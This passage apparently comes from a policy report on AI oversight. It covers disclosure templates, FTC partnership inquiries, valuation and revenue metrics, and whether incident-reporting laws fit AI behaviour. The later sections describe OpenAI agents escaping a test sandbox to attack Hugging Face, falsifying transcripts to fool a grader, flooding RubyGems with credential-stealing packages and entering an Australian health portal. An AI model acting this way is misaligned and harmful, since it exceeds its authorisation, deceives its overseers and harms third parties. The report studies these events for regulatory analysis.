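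The February figure offers a limited check on whether the rating model overcounted Claude-led tasks in August. If Anthropic used the same rating model and rules in both months, the model cannot have wrongly credited Claude with much more than 1% of human-led tasks in February, or the total would have been higher. Mistakes at that rate could not produce 26% in August. This check fails if Anthropic changed the rating model, or if many more tasks were borderline in August, which seems likely if Claude was taking on more of the work. It also doesn't rule out undercounting. If the rating model missed half of the tasks that Claude led, the true figure for August would be about 52%.

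An official could not correct for bias by guessing which answer Anthropic would prefer, because a high figure could impress investors and a low one could reassure regulators. Re-rating the tasks would take less work than an inspection. Two people who each spent ten minutes per task on 400 tasks would need about 133 hours in total. They would also need access to internal records, which METR's embedded team may already have.

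### What a better template could fix

The failures so far fall into five groups, and better forms would help with some much more than others.

| Failure | Example | Would a better template cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Eight companies disclosed nothing about the properties of their training data | Mostly, if the developer has the information |
| Vagueness | OpenAI called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous" | Largely |
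| Late publication | The public learned of OpenAI's 80 losses of control only when California sued | Partly; it also takes a deadline and a penalty |
| Incomparable measures | IBM and Writer divide the cost of their models into different categories | Yes for simple quantities, much less for safety tests |
| Unverifiable claims | Anthropic's models rated how much of its research Claude leads | No |

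Some evidence suggests that companies leave out less when they are asked specific questions. Earlier researchers found that, of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their model weights, 11 had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they did so. The 2025 Index then asked 13 companies directly what they do to prevent theft, and Wan and colleagues found that eight had disclosed this, some for the first time. The comparison is rough because the two groups of companies differ.

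A template could reduce vagueness by asking developers to specify, for each commitment, which test result triggers a safeguard, what the safeguard is, and who confirms that it is in place. If OpenAI had written its cybersecurity rule this way, the Midas Project would have had either a much stronger complaint or no grounds for one.

Developers' cost figures are hard to compare because companies use different categories. IBM divides its $10 million between data processing, experiments, the main training run and later training, while Writer reports about $6 million for computing and $1.5 million for research and development. A reader cannot tell which company spent more on experiments, but a form with fixed categories would solve this. Safety disclosures are harder to standardise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that frontier developers rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks,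 and that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. A regulator could require every developer to run the same test, but the companies could then train their models to pass it.

A disclosure form cannot make a claim true, and *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that even tests of a model's behaviour are not enough to verify the safety claims regulators now ask developers to make. A template can still prepare for verification by requiring developers to say what evidence supports each claim, where they keep it and for how long. For the 26% figure, that would mean keeping the 400 tasks, the rating instructions and the model's answers so that an inspector could repeat the exercise a year later.

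## What can be learned about valuation, capital flows and concentration

Financial figures are easier to check than Anthropic's claim about the share of its research that Claude leads, because every payment appears in the accounts of at least two companies. An official who cannot get a figure from a developer can often get it from an investor, a supplier or a lender. Governments already have the power to demand most of these records, but they rarely use that power on AI developers, and the records they collect soon go out of date.

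### The FTC's study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand written reports from companies even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The orders asked for the agreements, the reasons behind them, the partnerships' effect on matters such as product releases, and the companies' own analyses of competition. The companies supplied information until September, and the agency published its findings in January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

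The main sums were already public.

| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The orders revealed more about the terms of the investments. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, but a cloud company can influence a developer without voting shares. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

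In at least one case, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. This term should matter to safety regulators too, because the developer might have broken the agreement by first trying a risky model on its own service, where it could watch how people used it.

The staff called the spending commitments "circular spending" because much of the investment returned to the investor as payment for computing. One cloud company had said publicly that its investment decisions were separate from its cloud contracts. Internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one cloud company listed a large cloud commitment as its first reason for the partnership. According to another document, the cloud company had little to lose, since it could resell the equipment or use it itself if the developer ran out of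 money.

The cloud companies also learned a great deal about the developers. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed what computing equipment AI would need in future. All three cloud companies also build their own AI models, so some of the outsiders who knew most about a developer's finances were its competitors. Regulators could ask the cloud companies for the same weekly figures if a developer is slow to provide them.

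The public version leaves out much of this detail. The law requires the FTC to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so the staff anonymised many findings and blacked out passages. Readers learn that "at least one" partnership contains a certain term, but often not which one. They also learn that some discounts on computing were much larger than certain advertised ones, but not how large. Even the full version could not show whether the developers paid less than other big customers, because the staff did not ask what those customers had negotiated.

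The commissioners disagreed about what the findings meant. According to the FTC, Lina Khan, then its chair, said the report showed how such partnerships can lock developers in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, voted to publish the report but objected to its chapter on possible effects on competition. Ferguson (2025) argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He was right, and the staff had said much the same, but the study's limited scope is also a reason to study more partnerships.

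The figures also went out of date quickly. The two spending commitments with known amounts came to at least $7 billion. Anthropic's commitments to all its suppliers now total about $895.4 billion, more than 100 times as much. Section 6(b) allows the FTC to demand annual reports as well as special ones, so it could ask developers and their cloud partners the same questions every year without a new law. This would give the FTC current figures, but the public would still see only what the agency chose to release.

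### Inquiries in the UK and Europe

Competition authorities in the UK and the EU mostly asked whether the partnerships were mergers. As well as the two cases described earlier, the UK's CMA opened an investigation into Google's partnership with Anthropic in October 2024 and closed it the following month. By June 2024 the European Commission had decided that Microsoft had not taken control of OpenAI, but it sent further questions about exclusivity clauses.

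A merger inquiry is a poor way to learn about a partnership because it normally ends once officials decide that no merger took place. The FTC, by contrast, could study contracts that fell well short of control. The CMA also reviewed the wider market for AI models and by April 2024 had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology companies, so the three partnerships the FTC studied were a small sample.

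France's competition authority opened an inquiry into generative AI in February 2024 and later called for more openness about large platforms' minority stakes. The European Commission could obtain the contracts through a sector inquiry, which lets it demand information from companies across an industry without first proving control or accusing any of them of an offence.

### What central banks can measure

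Central banks worry about who would lose money if AI companies disappointed their investors. In October 2025 both the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that high share prices, especially for AI companies, could fall sharply. In December the Bank cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside finance, mostly debt. A year after the IMF's warning, share prices around the world had fallen sharply as investors grew uneasy about debt-funded AI spending, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026).

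The Bank had to use industry estimates because no authority collects the total. Supervisors can examine loans made by the banks they oversee, but they see much less of the lending by private credit funds. The Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that authorities lacked comparable data and were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial companies use AI.

A supervisor could miss a bank's exposure to Anthropic even with access to the bank's own records. In the chip deals described earlier, the borrower is a company set up to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. The bank's list of borrowers would name that company, and the supervisor might not realise that repayment depends on Anthropic's rent. If five banks each lent to a different company of this kind, the borrowers would appear unrelated, even though all five relied on rent from Anthropic.

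Bank supervisors could fix this with their existing powers by asking, for every loan secured on AI chips, who rents the chips and who guarantees the debt. Private credit funds are harder to reach. In the United States, their managers send the SEC a confidential report called Form PF, and the SEC could add the same two questions to it.

### What Anthropic's prospectus disclosed

Anthropic's 400-page prospectus disclosed some information that the FTC had needed legal orders to obtain. For example, 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to a Reuters report carried in 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026). Officials can use this to see how much Anthropic would lose if either company stopped selling its models.

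The prospectus also disclosed information about who controls Anthropic. Before it was published, PitchBook (2026) listed the founders' voting power and the status of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, as unknowns. The Tech Portal reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

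Officials still need some skill to read the accounts. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had an accumulated deficit of $132.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). It had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Most of the deficit, $113.2 billion, used no cash and came from revaluing the convertible notes behind the company's recent net loss, along with similar instruments. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed the noteholders, and the accounts recorded the increase as a loss. Without these revaluations, the deficit would be about $19.7 billion.

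Another company's filing sometimes reveals a developer's contract before the developer does. In May, SpaceX's prospectus disclosed that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Investor.bg's *AI гигантът Anthropic е подал тайно документи за IPO в САЩ* reports that the payments run until May 2029, but either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Three years of payments would total $45 billion, but Anthropic could leave after paying about $3.75 billion. A regulator assessing whether Anthropic could survive a bad year should treat only the smaller sum as unavoidable.

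OpenAI has not published a prospectus. *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the company sent the SEC a confidential draft in June 2026 and announced this because it expected the news to leak. *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI hoped for a valuation of up to $1 trillion and might list as early as September.

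AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its prospectus, along with the earlier drafts, at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Because OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, the public may wait many months for these documents. For now, most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks and press reports. For example, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) relays the Financial Times' report that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion. The FTC could use Section 6(b) to demand OpenAI's audited accounts now, as it demanded the Microsoft agreements in 2024.

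### Pricing a company from 2% of its shares

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors would buy roughly 2% of the company, and the valuation is based on the assumption that the other 98% is worth the same per share.

Suppose new investors buy 300 million OpenAI shares at $100 each, and the company has 14 billion shares after the sale. Multiplying $100 by 14 billion gives a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but nobody has offered to pay that much for the whole company. If existing shareholders tried to sell another 3 billion shares at once, they might have to accept a much lower price.

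The new shares may also come with special rights. Investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares, which often entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold. If a buyer later pays $500 billion for the company in the example, the new investors' stake of about 2.1% would be worth $10.7 billion, so they would take back their $30 billion instead, or $100 a share. If all the other shares are ordinary, their owners would receive about $34 a share. The original $100 therefore paid for the right to be repaid first as well as for a share, and applying that price to the ordinary shares overstates what the company is worth.

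The economists Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect for 135 private US companies valued at more than $1 billion. They estimated that headline valuations were on average 48% too high. If OpenAI's $1.4 trillion valuation were overstated by the same proportion, the corrected figure would be about $950 billion. But the average may not apply to OpenAI, because the companies studied were much smaller and the terms of OpenAI's planned sale are not public.

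Officials could find out some of the terms without a new power. Gornall and Strebulaev used companies' certificates of incorporation, which set out the rights of each class of share. These certificates are public records in Delaware, where most large US start-ups are registered. Officials would still need an FTC order or a voluntary disclosure to see private side agreements, such as a promise to compensate an investor if the share price falls.

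A stock market listing removes some of these problems, but the value can still change quickly. In May 2026 private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion counting existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may have to issue later, for example to employees. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Including the shares it may have to issue, the company's value fell from about $2 trillion to $1.75 trillion during that day's trading.

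The offering covered only about 5% of that larger count, and most existing shareholders could not sell for up to six months. Anthropic itself was due to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An official judging whether Anthropic can pay its suppliers should look at its cash and its income from customers rather than its valuation.

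### Two run rates for OpenAI

Press reports in August 2026 put OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) at more than $40 billion. On September 29, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the company's "annual recurring revenue" at nearly $70 billion. If both figures measured the same thing, OpenAI's sales grew by about 75% in less than seven weeks.

Annual recurring revenue and run-rate figures may not be comparable. Annual recurring revenue usually covers only subscriptions and other income that a company expects to continue, while a run rate can include one-off sales. The two figures might also be based on different periods, such as the whole of July and a single good week in September. No law sets a standard definition of either measure, and no auditor has to check the figures before journalists report them.

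Even an accurate run rate can differ greatly from a year's revenue. OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, while its reported revenue for the year was $13 billion. Both figures can be correct, because a fast-growing company earns much more in December than in January.

Anthropic's accounts show how outsiders can use a filing to test such a claim. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that the company had a run rate of $47 billion in late May 2026. The first version of its prospectus left the latest run-rate figure blank, as Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) notes, but gave revenue of $11.56 billion for the three months to June. Four times that is about $46 billion, so the May figure looks reasonable, though outsiders had to wait five months to check it.

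Comparing the two companies is harder. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate, which looks close to OpenAI's $70 billion. But Futurum argues that Anthropic's accounting inflates its figures relative to those of some competitors. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud platform, which keeps $20. The developer records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs under gross accounting, but $80 of revenue under net accounting, with the same profit either way.

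The choice between gross and net revenue can decide whether a safety law applies. For example, a developer with $550 million in gross revenue, half of it from sales through cloud platforms that keep 20% of those sales, would have $495 million in net revenue. A law that covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue would apply to this developer only if it counted gross revenue.

Since 2020, SEC guidance has asked listed companies to define measures such as run rates and explain how they calculate them. This will help regulators interpret Anthropic's figures, but not OpenAI's while OpenAI remains private. States that set revenue thresholds could apply them consistently by requiring each developer to send an auditor's statement of its revenue for the year, calculated using one specified method.

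### Following $10 billion in a circle

When Anthropic listed, it also sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal. These companies design or make chips, or rent out computing power, so some of that money could return to them as sales.

Officials may struggle to trace such money, as a hypothetical example shows. A chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in a developer. The developer pays that money to a cloud provider for five years of computing, and the cloud provider spends it on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make.

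| Company | Cash | What its accounts show at once | What they show over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Pays $10 billion, receives $10 billion and spends $3 billion making the chips | $10 billion of shares, $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit before other costs | Gains or losses as the shares change in value |
| Developer | Receives $10 billion and pays $10 billion | $10 billion of new share capital and $10 billion of prepaid computing | Computing costs of $2 billion a year |
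| Cloud provider | Receives $10 billion and pays $10 billion | $10 billion of chips and a duty to supply $10 billion of computing | Sales of $2 billion a year, minus the falling value of the chips |

Over the five years, the chipmaker and the cloud provider report combined sales of $20 billion, although nobody outside the three companies has bought anything. Each set of accounts could be accurate, because the chipmaker did sell chips to the cloud provider and the developer did buy computing.

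The chipmaker has in effect exchanged chips for shares. If it could not have sold those chips to anyone else, it gave up only the $3 billion they cost to make, so it would still gain if the shares were worth $6 billion. It might therefore agree to a share price that an ordinary investor would refuse, and that price would set the developer's valuation. If chips are scarce and another customer would have paid $10 billion for them, the chipmaker gave up that $10 billion and has no such reason to overpay.

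Suppliers have long financed their customers, and this can work well. If the developer uses the computing to earn more than $10 billion from outside customers, all three companies may profit. If the developer fails, the chipmaker's shares in it could become worthless, and the chipmaker's future sales would fall. The cloud provider is safe in this example because the developer paid in advance. If the developer had been paying monthly, the cloud provider or its lenders would be the first to bear the cost of the chips.

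Anthropic's figures suggest that its demand for computing does not come mainly from such circles. The $26 billion would cover only about 3% of its commitments, and the company earned $33.24 billion from customers in nine months. But it owes suppliers $69.8 billion over the next year, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue, so it needs to keep growing or use its savings.

Ordinary accounts would not link the three payments. US accounting rules require companies to disclose important dealings with related parties, such as a business they control. A small shareholding does not usually make the developer a related party of the chipmaker, and in the example the chipmaker sells nothing directly to the developer. The FTC could find the link by ordering all three companies to produce every agreement they signed with one another in the same period. If the chipmaker is listed, the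 SEC could also ask it how much of its sales depended on its own investments.

### Deciding which companies compete

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. If four companies have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with a score above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

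Suppose those four companies sell the most capable AI models. A lawyer for one of them argues that many customers would be just as happy with cheaper models, including ones they can download for free and run through a hosting company. Officials accept the argument and count ten smaller suppliers as part of the market, which together sell as much as the original four. The four companies' sales have not changed, but their shares fall to 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and each of the ten added suppliers has 5%. The index is now 400 + 225 + 100 + 25 + 250, or 1,000.

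How the market is defined could determine whether officials challenge a merger. If the third and fourth companies merged, the index for the narrow market would rise by 400 points to 3,400. Under the guidelines, officials presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. In the wider market, the index would rise by only 100 points to 1,100, and the presumption would not apply.

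To choose between the two markets, officials usually ask what customers would do if the price of the most capable models rose by about 5%. If enough would switch to cheaper models to make the increase unprofitable, those models belong in the same market. Developers and cloud platforms have the best evidence, because their records show which customers moved to another model after a price change. The answer could vary by task. A company that sorts customer emails may switch easily, while one that searches for security flaws may need the best model available.

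Market shares also depend on the measure used. A developer with a popular free chatbot may have a large share of users but a small share of revenue. Reporting gross revenue also raises a company's share relative to a rival that reports net revenue. Officials cannot calculate shares of use from public documents, because the companies in the 2025 transparency index published no detailed usage figures.

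The index also does not account for partial ownership. Google competes with Anthropic but holds a stake in it worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. If the company with 30% of the narrow market controlled the one with 10%, officials could count them as one company, and the index would be 3,600. If the larger company held only non-voting shares in the smaller one, the index would still be 3,000 under the standard formula, even though the larger company would have less reason to compete hard against a company whose profits it shares.

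A low concentration score for AI models could also hide a shortage further up the supply chain. In 2023, one of the cloud companies in the FTC study wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing. Ten small developers that cannot get enough chips to train a better model do little to restrain the large ones. Officials would need to calculate market shares separately for chips, cloud computing and models.

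The FTC's 2024 orders could not have settled any of this, because they went only to companies in the three partnerships. The staff acknowledged that they would need facts from others in the market to judge the effect on competition. The FTC could use Section 6(b) to get those facts, but under the Paperwork Reduction Act an agency normally needs clearance from the White House budget office to ask ten or more companies the same questions. The wider market in the example has fourteen companies, so the FTC would probably need that clearance to find out whether the wider market was the right one to measure.

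## Whether system behaviour fits the categories the law uses

Officials have to define an incident before they can require anyone to report one. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under California's SB 53, although legislators wrote that law partly to learn about models escaping their developers' control. This is uncertain because the duty depends on whether the agents' conduct counts as deception and how much danger it revealed.

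### From behaviour to legal consequence

Applying a law to an AI system takes four steps. Someone observes a behaviour, measures it, decides whether it satisfies each element (required condition) of a legal definition, and applies the legal consequence.

OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until July 20. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models less will find fewer incidents to report.

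Later still, investigators counted agents, messages and falsified transcripts, but SB 53 depends on injuries, the value of damaged property and the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's logs could not show what the attack cost Hugging Face, so an official would have had to ask the victim.

Even when a system's behaviour has been measured well, it may still be unclear whether that behaviour meets a legal definition. For example, regulators could use a log to prove that an agent wrote a false entry in its transcript, but not to settle whether it used a "deceptive technique", because lawyers disagree about whether deception requires an intention and what an intention would be in a machine.

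Finally, even when a system's behaviour fits a legal category, the consequence may be too small to matter. Under SB 53, a developer reporting an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services has to give the date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the law does not let the office demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. OpenAI's voluntary public report contained much more than the law would have required.

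### California's definition

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident".

| Kind of incident | Does the Hugging Face attack qualify? | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them, that results in death or bodily injury | No | Injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
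| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No | Injury |
| A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Unclear | Deception and increased risk |

The catastrophic-risk category includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developers' control, so the attack was the right type of event but too small to qualify. The thresholds can produce odd results. A developer would have to report losing control of a model operating a warehouse robot if the robot bruised one worker, but would not have to report a model that stole $900 million without hurting anyone or deceiving the developer.

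Legislators added the words "death or bodily injury" in the final amendments, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A California Legislature analysis describes those amendments as limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Without the injury requirement, the loss-of-control category would probably have covered the attack.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the remaining category, deception, in July, when the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later finding that agents had falsified records and tried to fool an imagined grader is stronger evidence of deception. OpenAI could reply that the grader did not exist, so the agents had no monitoring to subvert. This seems weak because the statute refers to what the model uses deception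 for and does not require it to succeed. OpenAI could argue more convincingly that the escape itself was not deceptive, because the agents got out through software flaws.

The testing exception probably does not help OpenAI. It covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a sandbox. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave the test or enter another company's servers. The exception would fit Anthropic's sandbox scenarios better, because a model that escaped one of them by deception would have shown the behaviour the test was meant to reveal.

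Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish. Arnold and Llerena think an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the statute describes. The opposite reading is also reasonable, since hundreds of agents attacked a real company together without human direction, and the statute lists autonomous cyberattacks as a route to catastrophe. The developer makes this judgement first, and if it decides that the risk has not materially increased, officials may never learn that the question arose.

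California took the narrow view that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reports. Pho also reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An auditor might have noticed the message board, but a shutdown switch would have done little in July because OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking anyone.

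### The same incident in New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53, according to Arnold and Llerena. If the attack happened again after New York's law takes effect in January 2027, the same elements would be in doubt.

New York's shorter deadline may also start sooner. Developers have 72 hours from forming a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, whereas in California they have 15 days from discovering it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Counting from July 20, a report would have been due on July 23 in New York and August 4 in California. New York's regulators can also make rules to implement the law, so they may be able to clarify what counts as deception without new legislation.

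The EU AI Act has no $1 billion threshold, but its definition has a different gap. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to LawAI, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in EU law, and no public information points to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. Only harm to property might fit the EU definition, but "property" there seems to mean physical objects, so stolen data may not count. California includes intangible property, so stolen data could count towards its threshold, but the amount, which matters less in the EU, was too small.

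This happened because the EU's legislators wrote the definition for AI systems built for a specific purpose, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Its code of practice, which OpenAI signed, requires developers to report when a model's involvement leads directly or indirectly to such a breach, and gives them five days to file the first report. Neither document binds a court. LawAI argues that the Commission's reading is still right, because reporting is meant to tell regulators about dangers that only developers can see.

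Whether an incident began in a test matters less in the EU than in California. The Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial tests, so a developer cannot easily claim that an incident falls outside the Act because it began during testing. Whether the model was on the EU market matters more. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that did most of the damage, so on a narrow reading the Act did not cover it. The strongest argument for a duty to report is that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the incident, on July 9, while the agents were already at work.

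OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the definition may partly explain the difference. This uncertainty also means that the Hugging Face report is not good evidence that the EU's rule works, since a company that read the rule more narrowly could have chosen not to report the attack.

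### An Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, at least ten days later. That delay would have exceeded New York's 72-hour reporting deadline but might have fallen within California's 15-day deadline.

But neither deadline would have applied unless the event met the definition. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the access, and the public record does not establish deception or a materially increased risk of catastrophe. In the EU, the case for reporting would again depend on the Commission's guidelines and on which model was involved. According to LawAI, OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office.

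None of these laws is designed to warn the victim. A developer reports to an office in California, New York or Brussels. SB 53 lets California pass an incident report to the federal government but does not mention foreign governments. Australia may have needed the information more urgently than any of those offices, because it had to find out whether the agent had seen patients' records and block the route the agent had used to get in.

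Other laws can put the duty to disclose on the company that was breached. All 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). If the agents had taken such information from Hugging Face, Hugging Face might have had to notify its users, while OpenAI had no clear duty to tell California.

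### Computing and revenue as stand-ins for danger

These incident definitions apply only to certain models and companies, which the law selects mainly by computing power and revenue. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations includes any later fine-tuning. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in its first training run would fall below the threshold. If its developer then used another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would put the model above it.

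Training computation gives a reasonable first estimate of capability, and a developer can calculate it roughly before training starts, but it is a poor guide to whether an incident matters. According to LawAI, public information does not reveal whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack crossed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. If it did not, SB 53 would have encouraged but not required OpenAI to report that model's conduct, however serious it was. OpenAI could still have had to report GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack if that model crossed the threshold. LawAI would instead require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training. Developers would then have to do more monitoring of small models, most of which are harmless.

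SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, and uses the $500 million revenue threshold only for other duties. An earlier version set that threshold at $100 million to avoid burdening start-ups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The definition of catastrophe also changed, from more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a July version (California State Assembly, 2025) to a final version that counts more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Legislators have to set thresholds somewhere, but officials should not assume that a company just below one is safe.

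Regulators would do better to use computing power and revenue to decide who must monitor and report, and tests of the model to decide which safeguards it needs. The EU already combines a compute threshold with judgement. Exceeding the 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption that the heavier duties apply, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model with comparable capabilities or impact. This catches dangerous models that the threshold alone would miss, but a developer below it cannot be sure in advance that it will avoid the heavier duties.

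### Intent and permission

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Lack of authorisation is the easier element to prove in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI could authorise its agents to attack its own test programs, but it could not authorise them to enter another company's servers.

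Intent is harder to establish, because legally it must belong to a person or a company. If OpenAI had hired a human security tester who went beyond the assignment and broke into Hugging Face, prosecutors could charge the tester, but they cannot charge an AI agent because it is not a legal person. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to hack, but apparently not to hack Hugging Face. METR's finding that the agents attacked mainly to learn how a grader worked helps explain their behaviour, but it does not show what anyone at OpenAI intended.

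Merken and Scarcella explain that prosecutors could argue the company knowingly or recklessly allowed the misconduct. Staff saw the agents' message board on June 27 and let the test continue, which would be important evidence. But being careless about what an agent might do is different from intending it to enter a particular computer. LawAI thinks prosecutors have an arguable case and should test it, and wants Congress to amend the Act to cover developers who recklessly cause break-ins through AI agents. That change would also burden honest security research, which involves agents that attack computers too, so Congress would need to say what precautions make a test reasonable.

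SB 53 tries to avoid the problem by letting a model's unsupervised conduct count towards a catastrophic risk when it would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". But the test still depends on intention, because theft by a human requires it. The law handles cyberattacks better by listing them separately, with no comparison to a human crime.

Officials investigating intent would also need a record of which employees saw each warning and what they decided, because a log of the agent's commands would not contain this information.

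### Copies inside a model

Copyright law raises a similar problem about a more basic fact, which is what a model's weights contain. Weights are numbers, and nobody can read a song by looking at them. In November 2025 two courts had to decide whether weights could still contain a copy of a work.

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had produced recognisable versions of them in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as reproduction under German law, even though the words existed only as values spread across its weights.

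A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that this took place in the UK. The remaining question was whether the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that the model was not one, because it did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures.

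The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The courts applied different laws. The Munich court could infer from outputs that the lyrics were in the model, while the London court proceeded on the basis that the pictures were not in the model before it. A London court might decide differently about a model that reliably reproduced whole pictures, and higher courts may change the law in either country.

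A regulator could therefore ask a developer for an extraction test. The developer would prompt its model for passages from, say, 500 protected songs and record how many consecutive words of the output matched each song. The test would have to run without output filters, which can stop a model from printing lyrics that its weights still encode. A low count would not prove that no copy existed, because another prompt might extract more of the lyrics. A court would still have to decide how many matching words amount to a reproduction.

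### When a court can presume a defect

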